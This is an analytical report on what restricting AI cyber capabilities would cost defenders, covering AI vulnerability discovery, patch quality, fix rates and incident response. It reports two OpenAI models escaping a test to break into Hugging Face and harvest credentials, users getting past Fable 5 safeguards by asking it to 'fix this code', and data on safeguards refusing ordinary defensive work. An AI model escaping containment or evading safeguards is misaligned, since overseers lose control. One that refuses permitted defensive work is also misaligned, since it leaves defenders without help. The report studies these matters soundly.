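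Mythos Preview found a flaw in the wolfSSL library and built an exploit that could forge certificates. An attacker could have used it to host a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors. The flaw's severity score is 9.3 out of 10. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) lists the affected versions as 3.12.0 up to but not including 5.9.1, and notes that the library is vulnerable only if its user has also switched on one of two other signature types. wolfSSL reserved the CVE number on 30 March and published the entry on 9 April.

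The forged certificate probably made the fix harder to postpone, because a missing size check alone can look like untidy programming. Under reading B, a defender would lose AI help with both finding the missing check and forging the certificate, while under Fable 5.2's rules, an unverified defender would lose help only with the forgery.

Anthropic's public list contains twelve other CVE entries for wolfSSL from the same programme, with ratings from low to high.

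### Other search programmes

AI models were finding serious flaws before Mythos Preview existed. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

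Other organisations had their own systems by then. Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory error in the database program SQLite in 2024, before the faulty code reached an official release. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs and 18 that were already there. OpenAI tested its security agent, Aardvark, on code with known and planted flaws, and reported in October 2025 that it found 92% of them. Planted flaws are artificial, but they let testers count how many a system missed. Nobody can work this out from Glasswing's totals, because the number of flaws in the scanned projects is unknown.

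Engineers at AISLE have found more vulnerabilities in curl than any other group or individual, including Anthropic. They spent about a year searching its code with their AI tools, and their findings led to 35 published CVEs. Stenberg praises the accuracy of the findings and gives part of the credit to the skilled people who worked on them. A good harness and experienced staff can evidently make up for much of what a restricted model would add.

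Whether such programmes would replace the lost help depends on how many developers adopt the restriction. If only Anthropic restricted its strongest models, AISLE could carry on with other models. If all the large developers adopted reading B, AISLE would be blocked too, unless it had verified access or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's safeguards. OpenVuln, another search programme, already runs on the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

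### The dispute over quality

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has been the most persistent critic of Glasswing's results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, out of 93,450 published in 2026 up to early November. That is about 0.5%, or 63 a month, whereas the project's launch announcement cited thousands of high and critical flaws.

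The 442 CVEs are a useful check on the headline numbers, but CVEs are a poor measure of how much a search has found. Many fixes never get their own entry. Mozilla explicitly credited only three CVEs to Mythos Preview when it released its 271 Firefox fixes, so a CVE count misses nearly all of that work. Findings also stay confidential until their disclosure window closes. And a CVE count gives a flaw in a library on billions of devices the same weight as one in a program with a hundred users.

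Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a coded fingerprint that outsiders can later check against the details. About 1,650 entries are now labelled "duplicate", up from two in September. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings, so the label isn't evidence that anyone else found the same flaw. VulnCheck's complaint about duplicates therefore rests partly on a misunderstanding, because it takes the label as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws first.

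More than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries repeat another entry. If the candidates outside the ledger are anywhere near as repetitive, 37,966 is well above the number of distinct flaws. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after noticing the repeats and withdrawing some other findings.

VulnCheck also finds it suspicious that the share of valid findings rose to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals piled up. Much of this is explained by how the rate is defined, since it records the outside firms' verdicts and includes duplicates. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compares VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and points out that the rate also covers only about 17% of all candidates. The rate doesn't fall when a maintainer later rejects a finding either, which gives VulnCheck some reason for suspicion.

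The model's severity ratings have held up less well. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at ledger findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Claude's figure is high partly because Anthropic sends the findings it considers most serious for review first. The gap is still large, and the maintainers' figure is also lower than the outside firms' 62.4%.

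curl is the best-documented case of maintainers disagreeing with the model. In May, Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities there. Patrick Garrity, who writes VulnCheck's analyses, relates that the maintainers accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three as false positives.

A larger batch arrived in November through OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends maintainers reports without human review. curl's maintainers had asked to join and received 45 reports in one email. When VulnCheck counted, 34 of the reports had been published. The maintainers had rejected 19 of those as vulnerabilities, accepted six, and had nine left to assess.

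The maintainers have since reached a verdict on all 45, which Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sets out:

- 5 were vulnerabilities (11%), all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs (80%).
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, almost exactly the share of Glasswing findings that the outside firms had confirmed as valid in May. But the program's maintainers considered only 11% of the reports to be vulnerabilities. This difference may explain much of the dispute over quality. A reviewing firm can call a fault real once it reproduces it, while a maintainer also considers whether anyone could plausibly exploit it and whether the project ever promised to protect against it. The maintainers' standard comes closer to measuring the benefit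 that would be lost, since that benefit depends on preventing attacks.

Curl's 11% doesn't generalize to every project. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. The scanner rated 44 of the findings low and one medium, so it hadn't exaggerated their severity much. People and AI systems also search curl constantly, so it may have few serious flaws left. Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl in 2026 by mid-November, and at most six of them came from the two Anthropic batches. He thinks somebody else would probably have found and reported the same problems if curl hadn't signed up for the scanner.

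Results elsewhere have been better. Penetration testers assessed 97 high and critical findings across 48 projects from an early version of OSS Scanner. Anthropic says 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. Testers made these judgments, not maintainers, so they may be generous in the same way as the Glasswing rate. But Arapov, who does receive such reports, judged Anthropic's to be as good as those from people and sometimes better.

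Maintainers may need hours to dismiss a weak report that an AI produced in minutes. curl's maintainers were so overloaded by October that they moved all reports of low and medium severity into the open, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, called the change part of a "survival strategy". Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with their verified serious reports. A biology-style restriction would stop some of these weak reports along with the good ones, and the time it saved maintainers would slightly reduce defenders' loss.

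Cornelißen, who runs a small AI search programme, handles the problem by checking every finding and attaching a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. The programme has reported 120 findings in 15 projects this way. This method is slower, and it depends on the kind of proof that reading B would block.

None of these disputes covers what Glasswing's partners found in their own products. Cornelißen notes that when a company such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes a flaw it found in its own software, nothing appears in Anthropic's ledger. The partners' 10,000 high or critical flaws from the first month alone outnumber all the open-source findings that outside firms had confirmed by November, so VulnCheck's 0.5% can't measure the whole project. But outsiders can't check the 10,000. If the partners' severity ratings were too high as often as the open-source ones were, the true number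 of serious flaws could be closer to 6,000.

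## Writing patches and getting them installed

A confirmed flaw stays dangerous until somebody changes the code and users install the new version. The formula for the forgone defensive benefit therefore includes the share of findings that people would have fixed in time. That share is low in open source, which limits how much defenders gain from using AI to search for flaws and how much they would lose if a restriction blocked it.

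### From a private report to an installed fix

On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, a security fix usually starts with a private report to whoever administers the project. Most projects have one administrator, according to *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from Alpha-Omega, a programme that funds open-source security.

The maintainer first decides whether the report describes something the project should fix. A working exploit isn't enough to show that it does. The maintainers of Lodash, a popular JavaScript library, close around 95% of the reports they receive, including many with a working demonstration.

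If the report is valid, the maintainer reproduces the fault, writes a change and tests it. This work has to stay secret until release, so the maintainer does it in a private copy of the project. GitHub doesn't run the project's usual automatic tests in that copy, so the maintainer has to run them by hand.

AI agents can do most of the work of turning a vulnerability report into a tested patch. They can build the program, run the exploit, trace the fault to its cause, draft a change and run the tests. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems took 45 minutes on average to patch a flaw, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

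How much time this saves a maintainer depends on the flaw. In Alpha-Omega's experience, the code change is usually small, and first-timers mostly get stuck on the procedure around it. But some fixes are hard. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language for websites, released updates for two critical flaws. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) says that follow-up work to a 2024 audit had already found early signs of the problem behind one of them. Fixing it safely required deep expertise and difficult choices about compatibility and third-party extensions.

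People still control the review and release of patches. After a release, companies that package the software have to adopt the fix, and operators have to install it. PHP runs roughly 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known, so a very large number of operators had to install that PHP release. Health care organizations take an average of 491 days to patch their software, according to a US health official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. Drafting a patch two weeks faster would shorten a wait that long by only about 3%.

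### Why testing a patch takes an exploit

plexus-utils is a helper library for Maven, a tool that developers use to build Java programs. Among other things, it unpacks archives into a target folder. It used to accept a file named "../escape.txt", where the two dots mean "one folder up", so an attacker could place files outside the target.

In 2016 the project added a check that the file's full path begins with the path of the target folder. This stopped the reported attack, but the check compared only characters, without regard to where a folder name ends. If the target is /tmp/x/target, a file in /tmp/x/target_EVIL passes because its path begins with the same characters. The project closed this gap in 2025, more than nine years later.

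Anyone who reran the original exploit in 2016 would have concluded that the patch worked. A tester had to write a new exploit against the patched program to notice the gap in the patch.

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test. One AI agent turns a description of the flaw into a working exploit, and a second agent changes the code until the exploit fails. The first agent then attacks the patched program and looks for another way in. Every exploit that works becomes a test that the final patch has to pass.

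They ran the system on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a new way in after the patch had blocked the first exploit. They then tested the finished patches against exploits that neither agent had seen. The system's patches blocked 84.7% of the attack routes that the official fixes block, compared with 78.1% when Claude Code wrote a patch in a single pass, so the single pass left about 40% more routes open. The system also closed 62.5% of the gaps in the official fixes, compared with 42.1% for the single pass.

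Reading B blocks all dual-use work, including the exploit development that the attacking agent would do. A defender could still ask for a patch, and perhaps rerun an exploit that somebody else had supplied, but the model couldn't attack its own patch.

Older tools can replace part of this. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and waits for a crash. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) started a fuzzer from each flaw's original exploit and typically got 33 new variants within ten minutes, without using an AI model. But this method would miss flaws that don't cause a crash, such as the one in plexus-utils. A ban on AI-written exploits would therefore mostly harm the testing of patches for flaws in permission checks, file handling and other program logic.

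### How often AI patches are correct

The AI Cyber Challenge is the largest public trial of automatic patching. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI credit (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). The organisers gave the most points for repair, with up to six for a patch and up to two for an exploit, and tested each patch against every team's exploits.

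The teams' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 80% of those they found. DARPA describes the 43 as 68% of the flaws "identified", but that is the share of all planted flaws. The systems also supplied 11 patches for the 18 real flaws they found, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, and all 11 were for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

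DARPA's often-quoted cost of about $152 is for one successful task, not one patch. A task could be a patch, an exploit, a verdict on a security alert or a bundle of these.

Around 84% of the winning team's patches were correct, compared with 32% and 23% for two other finalists. Zhang and colleagues also gave two simpler agents the planted flaws along with working exploits. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check, and 26 of the 57 from the other agent that had done so. The two agents cost about $340 to run, and checking their patches took two person-weeks.

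Those agents used a model from February 2025. Shen and colleagues tested much newer ones on 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, and gave every agent a working exploit. Three results for the best agents show how much depends on the test:

| Agent | Blocked the original exploit | Blocked the variants too | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
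| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

Running all eleven agents on all the tasks cost about $6,500, or under $3 per attempt. Larger budgets barely helped, and there were 67 tasks that no agent solved. The task set as a whole is harder than average, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes.

An agent's patch for a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows how agents go wrong on such cases. The compiler packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later when another component tried to read them. The developers corrected the compiler, while the agent added a check where the program crashed, which stopped the reported crash but left the same mistake reachable through other functions.

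A patch can also remove the flaw but break something else. In one PHP bug, the range() function crashed on certain mixed inputs. A patch that rejects all mixed inputs stops the crash, but it also rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is meant to accept. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, use this example to argue for checking patches against the tests developers wrote for their own fix. On 112 real bugs, AI patches often stopped the crash but seldom passed those tests, and newer models did only slightly better.

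The most dangerous patches look correct but leave the flaw in place. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined 319 AI-written patches for Java programs and found that 24.8% were fully correct. Another 10.3% passed every functional test but remained exploitable, so they would have passed a company's automatic checks. Among patches for permission flaws, that share was 35%.

Google adds human review to catch these errors. Its CodeMender agent looks for a flaw's root cause with a debugger, fuzzing and other analysis tools, and a second model compares the old and new code for unwanted changes. Popa and Flynn (2025) reported in *Introducing CodeMender* that open-source projects had accepted 72 fixes in six months, each checked by researchers first. That is about twelve a month, far below the rate at which AI now finds flaws.

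In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service, so that eligible maintainers receive a proposed patch with the bug report. Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledge in *From Finding to Fixing* that many AI patches have had "net-negative value" for maintainers after accounting for review time. Google's engineers therefore review the patches before sending them, at least during the trial, and Google sends none to projects that restrict AI code.

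### Fix rates in open source and in companies

Anthropic's fix counts for open source look very different from its count for companies that repair their own software.

| Whose code | Date | Flaws reported | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source, high or critical only | 22 May 2026 | 530 | 75 |
| Open source, all severities, on the dashboard | 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 |
| Open source, all severities, in the public ledger | 2 November 2026 | 5,083 | 217 |
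| Companies' own code, severity not given | Three weeks to 22 May 2026 | Not given | Over 2,100 |

Critics quote the figure of 217, which is VulnCheck's count of ledger entries marked as fixed. Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, lists another 4,866 entries as reported but unfixed. The total of 5,083 is almost the same as the number of reports on the dashboard, so the two sources seem to cover the same flaws but differ in which fixes they record. The ledger may lag behind because Anthropic reveals an entry's details only when its disclosure window closes. The dashboard's count of 629 fixes is probably closer to the truth.

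Even so, that is only 12% of reports, compared with 14% of the more serious ones in May. Anthropic said in May that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. If that average covers only the flaws that already had a patch, it is too low, because the other 455 were still unpatched.

One of Anthropic's three reasons for the low number was the disclosure window. By convention, finders keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, and in May most of that time had yet to pass. By November the earliest reports were well past 90 days. But the public ledger had grown from 2,736 to 7,349 entries since early September, so many of the reports were probably still new, and the window remains a partial explanation.

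Anthropic also undercounts fixes. Some maintainers repair a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to look for the change itself.

The third reason is that maintainers are overloaded. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. By November, according to Anthropic, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, so they had at least seen most of them. Some of the burden was avoidable, because maintainers had probably spent time on many duplicate reports. In early October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. A month later the dashboard listed 3,225, after Anthropic had removed duplicates and withdrawn findings.

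Companies have fewer of these problems because they employ the people who write the fixes and don't have to coordinate with an outside volunteer. The 2,100 fixes, about 100 a day, came from customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code and proposes repairs. The figure doesn't include how many flaws were found or how serious they were, so it gives no fix rate.

Those companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model that is weaker than Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Defenders apparently need the strongest models less for ordinary patching than for finding flaws, so restricting only those models would hinder patching less.

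### What a finding is worth when repair is scarce

The low fix rate supports an objection to the whole argument that restrictions would weaken defence. If a project's maintainers can repair ten flaws a month and already have thirty waiting, another report doesn't increase the number they repair. If most projects are in this position, defenders would lose little from a restriction that blocks the use of AI to find flaws.

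Finding more flaws might do harm. Under the 90-day convention, details can become public before anyone has written a patch. A patch also reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the old and new code. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, described one result of this in Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. Some projects fix a flaw in their development version but forget to add the fix to the release that people use. The public note on the change often names the security advisory, so attackers can search for these cases. Nisimi searched for them and reported results "in the thousands". Anthropic warns that models like Mythos Preview make exploitation faster and cheaper, which makes every delay between a fix and its installation more dangerous.

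But the queue argument assumes that all findings are equally important. A maintainer who can fix ten bugs a month gains a lot from learning about a flaw that lets attackers forge certificates, because they can fix it before minor bugs. The argument is also weaker for companies with their own engineers. And publication has rarely led to harm so far. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic.

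A better reply is that AI help with repair is more valuable because repair is scarce. The formula multiplies its factors, so raising the share of flaws fixed in time from 12% to 24% would prevent as much harm as doubling the number of findings, if the extra fixes were similarly important. Anthropic seems to accept this reasoning. In August it set up a $35 million fund of AI credits for open-source security, which The Next Web (2026) says is for patching, automated repair and designs that prevent whole classes of attack.

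But the reply works only if AI speeds up the step that is causing the delay. An untested draft patch shifts work from writing to review, which is already the slow step. Maintainers save much more time when a patch comes with an exploit that worked before the change and fails after it, including in several variations. Reading B would allow the draft but block much of that evidence.

Some repairs avoid the problem by removing many flaws without anyone having to find each one. CodeMender added annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, that make the compiler insert checks on memory limits. Attackers used a memory flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones in 2023. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made that flaw, and most others of its type in the annotated code, impossible to exploit. This work counts as secure coding, so it should remain allowed under reading B, and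 it gives attackers no specific flaw to study.

Large vendors have less trouble writing fixes, but their customers still have to install them. The latest Palo Alto Networks release in May contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume.

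Installing patches in a hurry can cause outages. After a series of technology failures in November, the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). There was no evidence that the failures shared a cause, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. Still, an estimate of AI's defensive benefit should subtract the harm from outages caused by hurried patches.

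### Keeping repair open while discovery is closed

If defenders need the most help with repair, a developer could try to block the search for flaws but allow patch writing. Anthropic already attempts this in its July categories, which treat fixes for simple or known vulnerabilities as benign. Claude Security, which has run its scans on Mythos 5 since August, takes another approach. According to SecurityWeek, customers receive findings and suggested fixes for code they own but have no direct access to the model. A person has to approve each fix.

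The launch of Fable 5 showed how hard it is to draw the line for a general-purpose model. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) collected complaints the day after the release. Matt Suiche, who made the complaint about secure code, suspected the safeguards were reacting to keywords. Another researcher said that even asking for a code review triggered them. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said Fable refused even to read a blog post if it touched on security.

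These are a few early anecdotes, and Suiche thought it reasonable to start strict and loosen the rules later. Anthropic has since loosened them, but its page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers Fable 5.2, still tells users to expect "high fallback rates" on routine security tasks. According to the same page, Anthropic charges for some blocked biology requests but not for cyber requests blocked before any output, because false positive rates were lowest in biology and two other categories as of September. So after months of adjustment, the cyber safeguards still flagged harmless work more often than the biology ones did.

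This is partly because a patch request has to describe the flaw. It may include the bug report, the vulnerable code and an exploit, and the classifier reads all of them. A developer could allow repairs only for flaws on a public list such as the CVE catalogue, which would be easy to check, but maintainers most need help before a flaw becomes public. Allowing repairs of unknown flaws as well would let users find new flaws again, as the researchers showed when they asked Fable 5 to "fix this code".

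Mistaken blocks do less damage in repair than in discovery, because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is good at repair. It solved 56.8% of the tasks in PatchBench, close to the best agent's 59.2%. But it doesn't help a defender who wants to test a finished patch by attacking it, because it also blocks exploit development by default.

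## Analysing malware and live intrusions

Patching doesn't keep every attacker out, and one with a stolen password may not need a software flaw. Once an attacker is inside, defenders have to work out what happened and limit the damage. AI help prevents harm when it lets them contain the intrusion sooner.

A policy that blocked nearly the whole topic (reading A) would block malware and intrusion analysis by design. A policy that blocked all dual-use work (reading B) would block it only by mistake, but such mistakes are hard to avoid because analysts have to show the model real attack material.

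### From an alert to a diagnosis

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's networks for intruders. Its detection tools produce a constant stream of alerts, mostly about harmless events, and analysts decide which ones are real. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes this work at a large university, where two of the researchers were analysts for about fourteen months.

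Suppose an analyst gets an alert about traffic between the campus network and a suspicious internet address. The analyst looks up the address in services that track malicious sites, searches the logs for the machine involved, and traces that machine to its owner. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before. The analyst spends much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and little of it making the final judgement.

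If the alert is real, analysts read the logs to work out which commands the intruder ran, which accounts the intruder used and what data left the network. Intruders may also leave malware behind. Its authors often scramble the code to hide its purpose, so analysts have to unscramble it before they can read it. Analysts may also run the malware on an isolated machine to see which files it changes and which outside computers it contacts.

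Analysing malware and live intrusions produces indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a file's fingerprint or the address of the attacker's control server. Defenders search their other machines for the same traces and block the addresses.

A model can help defenders analyse an attack only if they give it the evidence, including the attacker's commands, exploit code and malware. But an attacker whose malware keeps failing could paste in the same code and ask what it does, and a filter based on the submitted text could not distinguish the two requests. The output requested is sometimes a better guide to the user's purpose, since a list of addresses to block is of little use to an attacker, though a readable version of scrambled malware could help either side.

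Fable 5's safeguards seem to have made this kind of mistake at launch. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO Online that the system had moved routine incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that still helped him (*Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks*, 2026). These were one person's first tests, and Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards.

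### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known case of safeguards hindering incident response comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The agent reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI later announced that two of its models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test, as Sherman recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026).

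Hugging Face was already using language models to separate real security signals from daily noise, and this system flagged the intrusion. Investigators then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline, extract indicators of compromise, identify which credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

The log was so long partly because the attacker was an AI. Fortune (2026) later put the total at 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. An agent can try a route, abandon it and start another with almost no effort, but defenders have to read through the failures to find the few actions that worked.

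The investigators first tried leading commercial models over the internet. They had to submit large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attacker's control system, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours, while Hugging Face says such work usually takes days.

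The days saved measure the help Hugging Face received despite the block. Its loss from the block was the time investigators spent on failed requests and on switching models, plus anything GLM-5.2 missed that a commercial model would have found. Hugging Face gave no figure for either. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, says the switch delayed the response but doesn't say by how much.

Even if the length of the delay were known, the harm it caused would be hard to estimate. The attack ended on 13 July, so if the log analysis began after that, a delay of a few hours gave the agent no more time inside. The delay could still have mattered, because stolen credentials remain dangerous until someone revokes them.

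Hugging Face didn't name the providers, so outsiders can't check what rule the requests broke or whether another company's safeguards would have allowed them. The case still shows that safeguards in use in July 2026 could stop a real incident response team from doing ordinary forensic work.

People drew different conclusions from the case. Hugging Face wrote that it is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and said it was sharing its experience with the providers. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, took it as a reason to stop limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models will do, as Forlini reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders in the middle of an incident can't have tools that flag their accounts or refuse to examine malicious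 code. Delangue has an interest in this view because his business is built on open models.

After such a refusal, the analyst has to go back to doing the work by hand while the attacker carries on, which Talos calls the "safety penalty". Talos argues that Hugging Face lost relatively little because its business is hosting open-weight models and it could switch to one at short notice, which most organisations can't do. The case therefore probably understates what a hospital or a small manufacturer would lose. But Talos has no data on how often refusals hold defenders up, and it advises security teams to start by measuring their own refusal rates.

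The loss is smaller for teams that would choose a local model anyway. Hugging Face said a further benefit of using GLM-5.2 was that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems. DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*, also gives privacy and cost as reasons to run forensic work locally. DeGrazia teaches a SANS course on doing this and so may have an interest in recommending it, but the privacy argument is valid regardless, and would be even if no provider blocked anything.

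### How often models refuse defenders

The most detailed count of such refusals is still the study of 2,390 competition prompts that Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data and testing company, published in March 2026. The fuller results include figures for each model and for more kinds of task:

| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Sent to GPT-4o | 10.2% |
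| Sent to Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation | 50.0% |
| About system hardening | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
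| About log analysis | 0% |

Attack vocabulary, meaning any of eleven words such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", does little to explain refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained a program to predict refusals and scored it by how often it ranked a refused prompt above an answered one; guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.572 using attack vocabulary and statements of authorisation, and 0.827 using a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning. A defender who deletes the word "payload" may therefore still get a refusal if the request as a whole resembles an attack.

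Campbell and colleagues suspect that statements of authorisation backfire because jailbreaks often contain false ones. They want models to analyse intent instead. But Linder and colleagues point out that attackers can hide their intent, and a model that trusted the words "I'm on the blue team" would help anyone who typed them. If a model can't check such a statement, the statement should probably make no difference.

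The percentages for individual tasks are less reliable than they look. Campbell and colleagues used a program that counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases. The list includes "I can't help", but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and counted 35% as refusals, while the program counted 50%. The program and the researchers agreed on 80% of the answers, so 35 of the 100 answers the program flagged were not refusals, and it missed five refusals among the other 100.

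If those error rates held for all the prompts, about 189 of the 291 counted refusals would be real and another 105 would have been missed. The total would be 294, so the overall rate of 12.2% may be about right because the two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel out. The 34.3% rate for malware analysis could easily be too high.

Besides the age of its models, the study has two limits that better counting would not fix. Each conversation was a single turn, so the refusal rates don't account for students who tried again. The study also didn't assign attack vocabulary at random, so prompts that contained it may also have asked for riskier things. In one example, a user who wanted to train competitors asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network. The model refused, and a cautious human expert might have done the same.

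No one appears to have repeated the study on current models. The closest test, *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), put 150 questions from a public security forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Experts had sorted the questions into benign, ambiguous and high-risk. The models answered almost all the benign questions, 75.3% of the ambiguous ones in full and another 19% of the ambiguous ones in part.

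The models rarely refused ambiguous questions outright, doing so in 9 of 400 attempts. In another 14 attempts, the provider's safeguards stopped the request before the model answered. Ten of these were among the 50 ambiguous questions put to GPT-5.6 Sol, which itself refused none. A study that looked for refusals only in the models' answers would have missed a fifth of that model's results. This matters for comparisons over time because developers rely more on separate classifiers now than they did in 2024.

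An earlier refusal also made later help less likely. When Yang and colleagues placed two invented refusals of the same question in the conversation before asking it again, full answers to ambiguous questions fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. Benign questions were almost unaffected and got full answers 397 times out of 400. An analyst who gets a refusal is probably better off starting a new conversation than arguing.

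The two studies suggest that current models refuse plainly defensive questions much less often than the 2024 models did, although the questions were different. Neither study tested what Hugging Face needed. Campbell and colleagues found no refusals for log analysis, the task that the commercial models blocked in July. The likely reason for the difference is that the students asked about logs, while Hugging Face submitted logs full of working attack code. Forum questions are short and rarely contain such code either. A useful replication would send records of real intrusions to current models with all their safeguards switched on and count how many are blocked.

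### What the help is worth when analysts get it

Security analysts use AI a lot, but mostly for tasks that look harmless. Banstola and colleagues cite a study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mainly wanted help making sense of what they saw, interpreting low-level machine records and improving their technical writing. The study supports the premise that defenders rely on AI more than it supports the claim that much of their work needs dual-use help.

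The strongest evidence on the value of that help comes from a randomised trial of an AI agent that Microsoft sells for sorting phishing reports, emails that employees have flagged as possible scams. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails. One group worked through a random queue without AI. The second group first saw the emails that the agent had classified as malicious, along with its verdicts and reasons. The third group got the emails in the same order as the second but didn't know that an AI had chosen it.

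Analysts with the full agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes that about 12% of reported emails are malicious, as in Microsoft's sample, and that the agent makes no mistakes. If 20% are malicious and the agent is less accurate, the gain falls to 3.1 times. Both figures assume that analysts look only at emails the agent flags. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from skipping the rest of the queue and about 17% from the agent's explanations.

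The analysts' F1 score, which combines the share of malicious emails they caught with the share of their alarms that were right, rose by 77%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. When Bono assumed the less accurate agent, the share of malicious emails that analysts caught did not differ significantly from that of the group without AI. The agent mainly saved time, which prevents harm only if analysts use it to stop other attacks.

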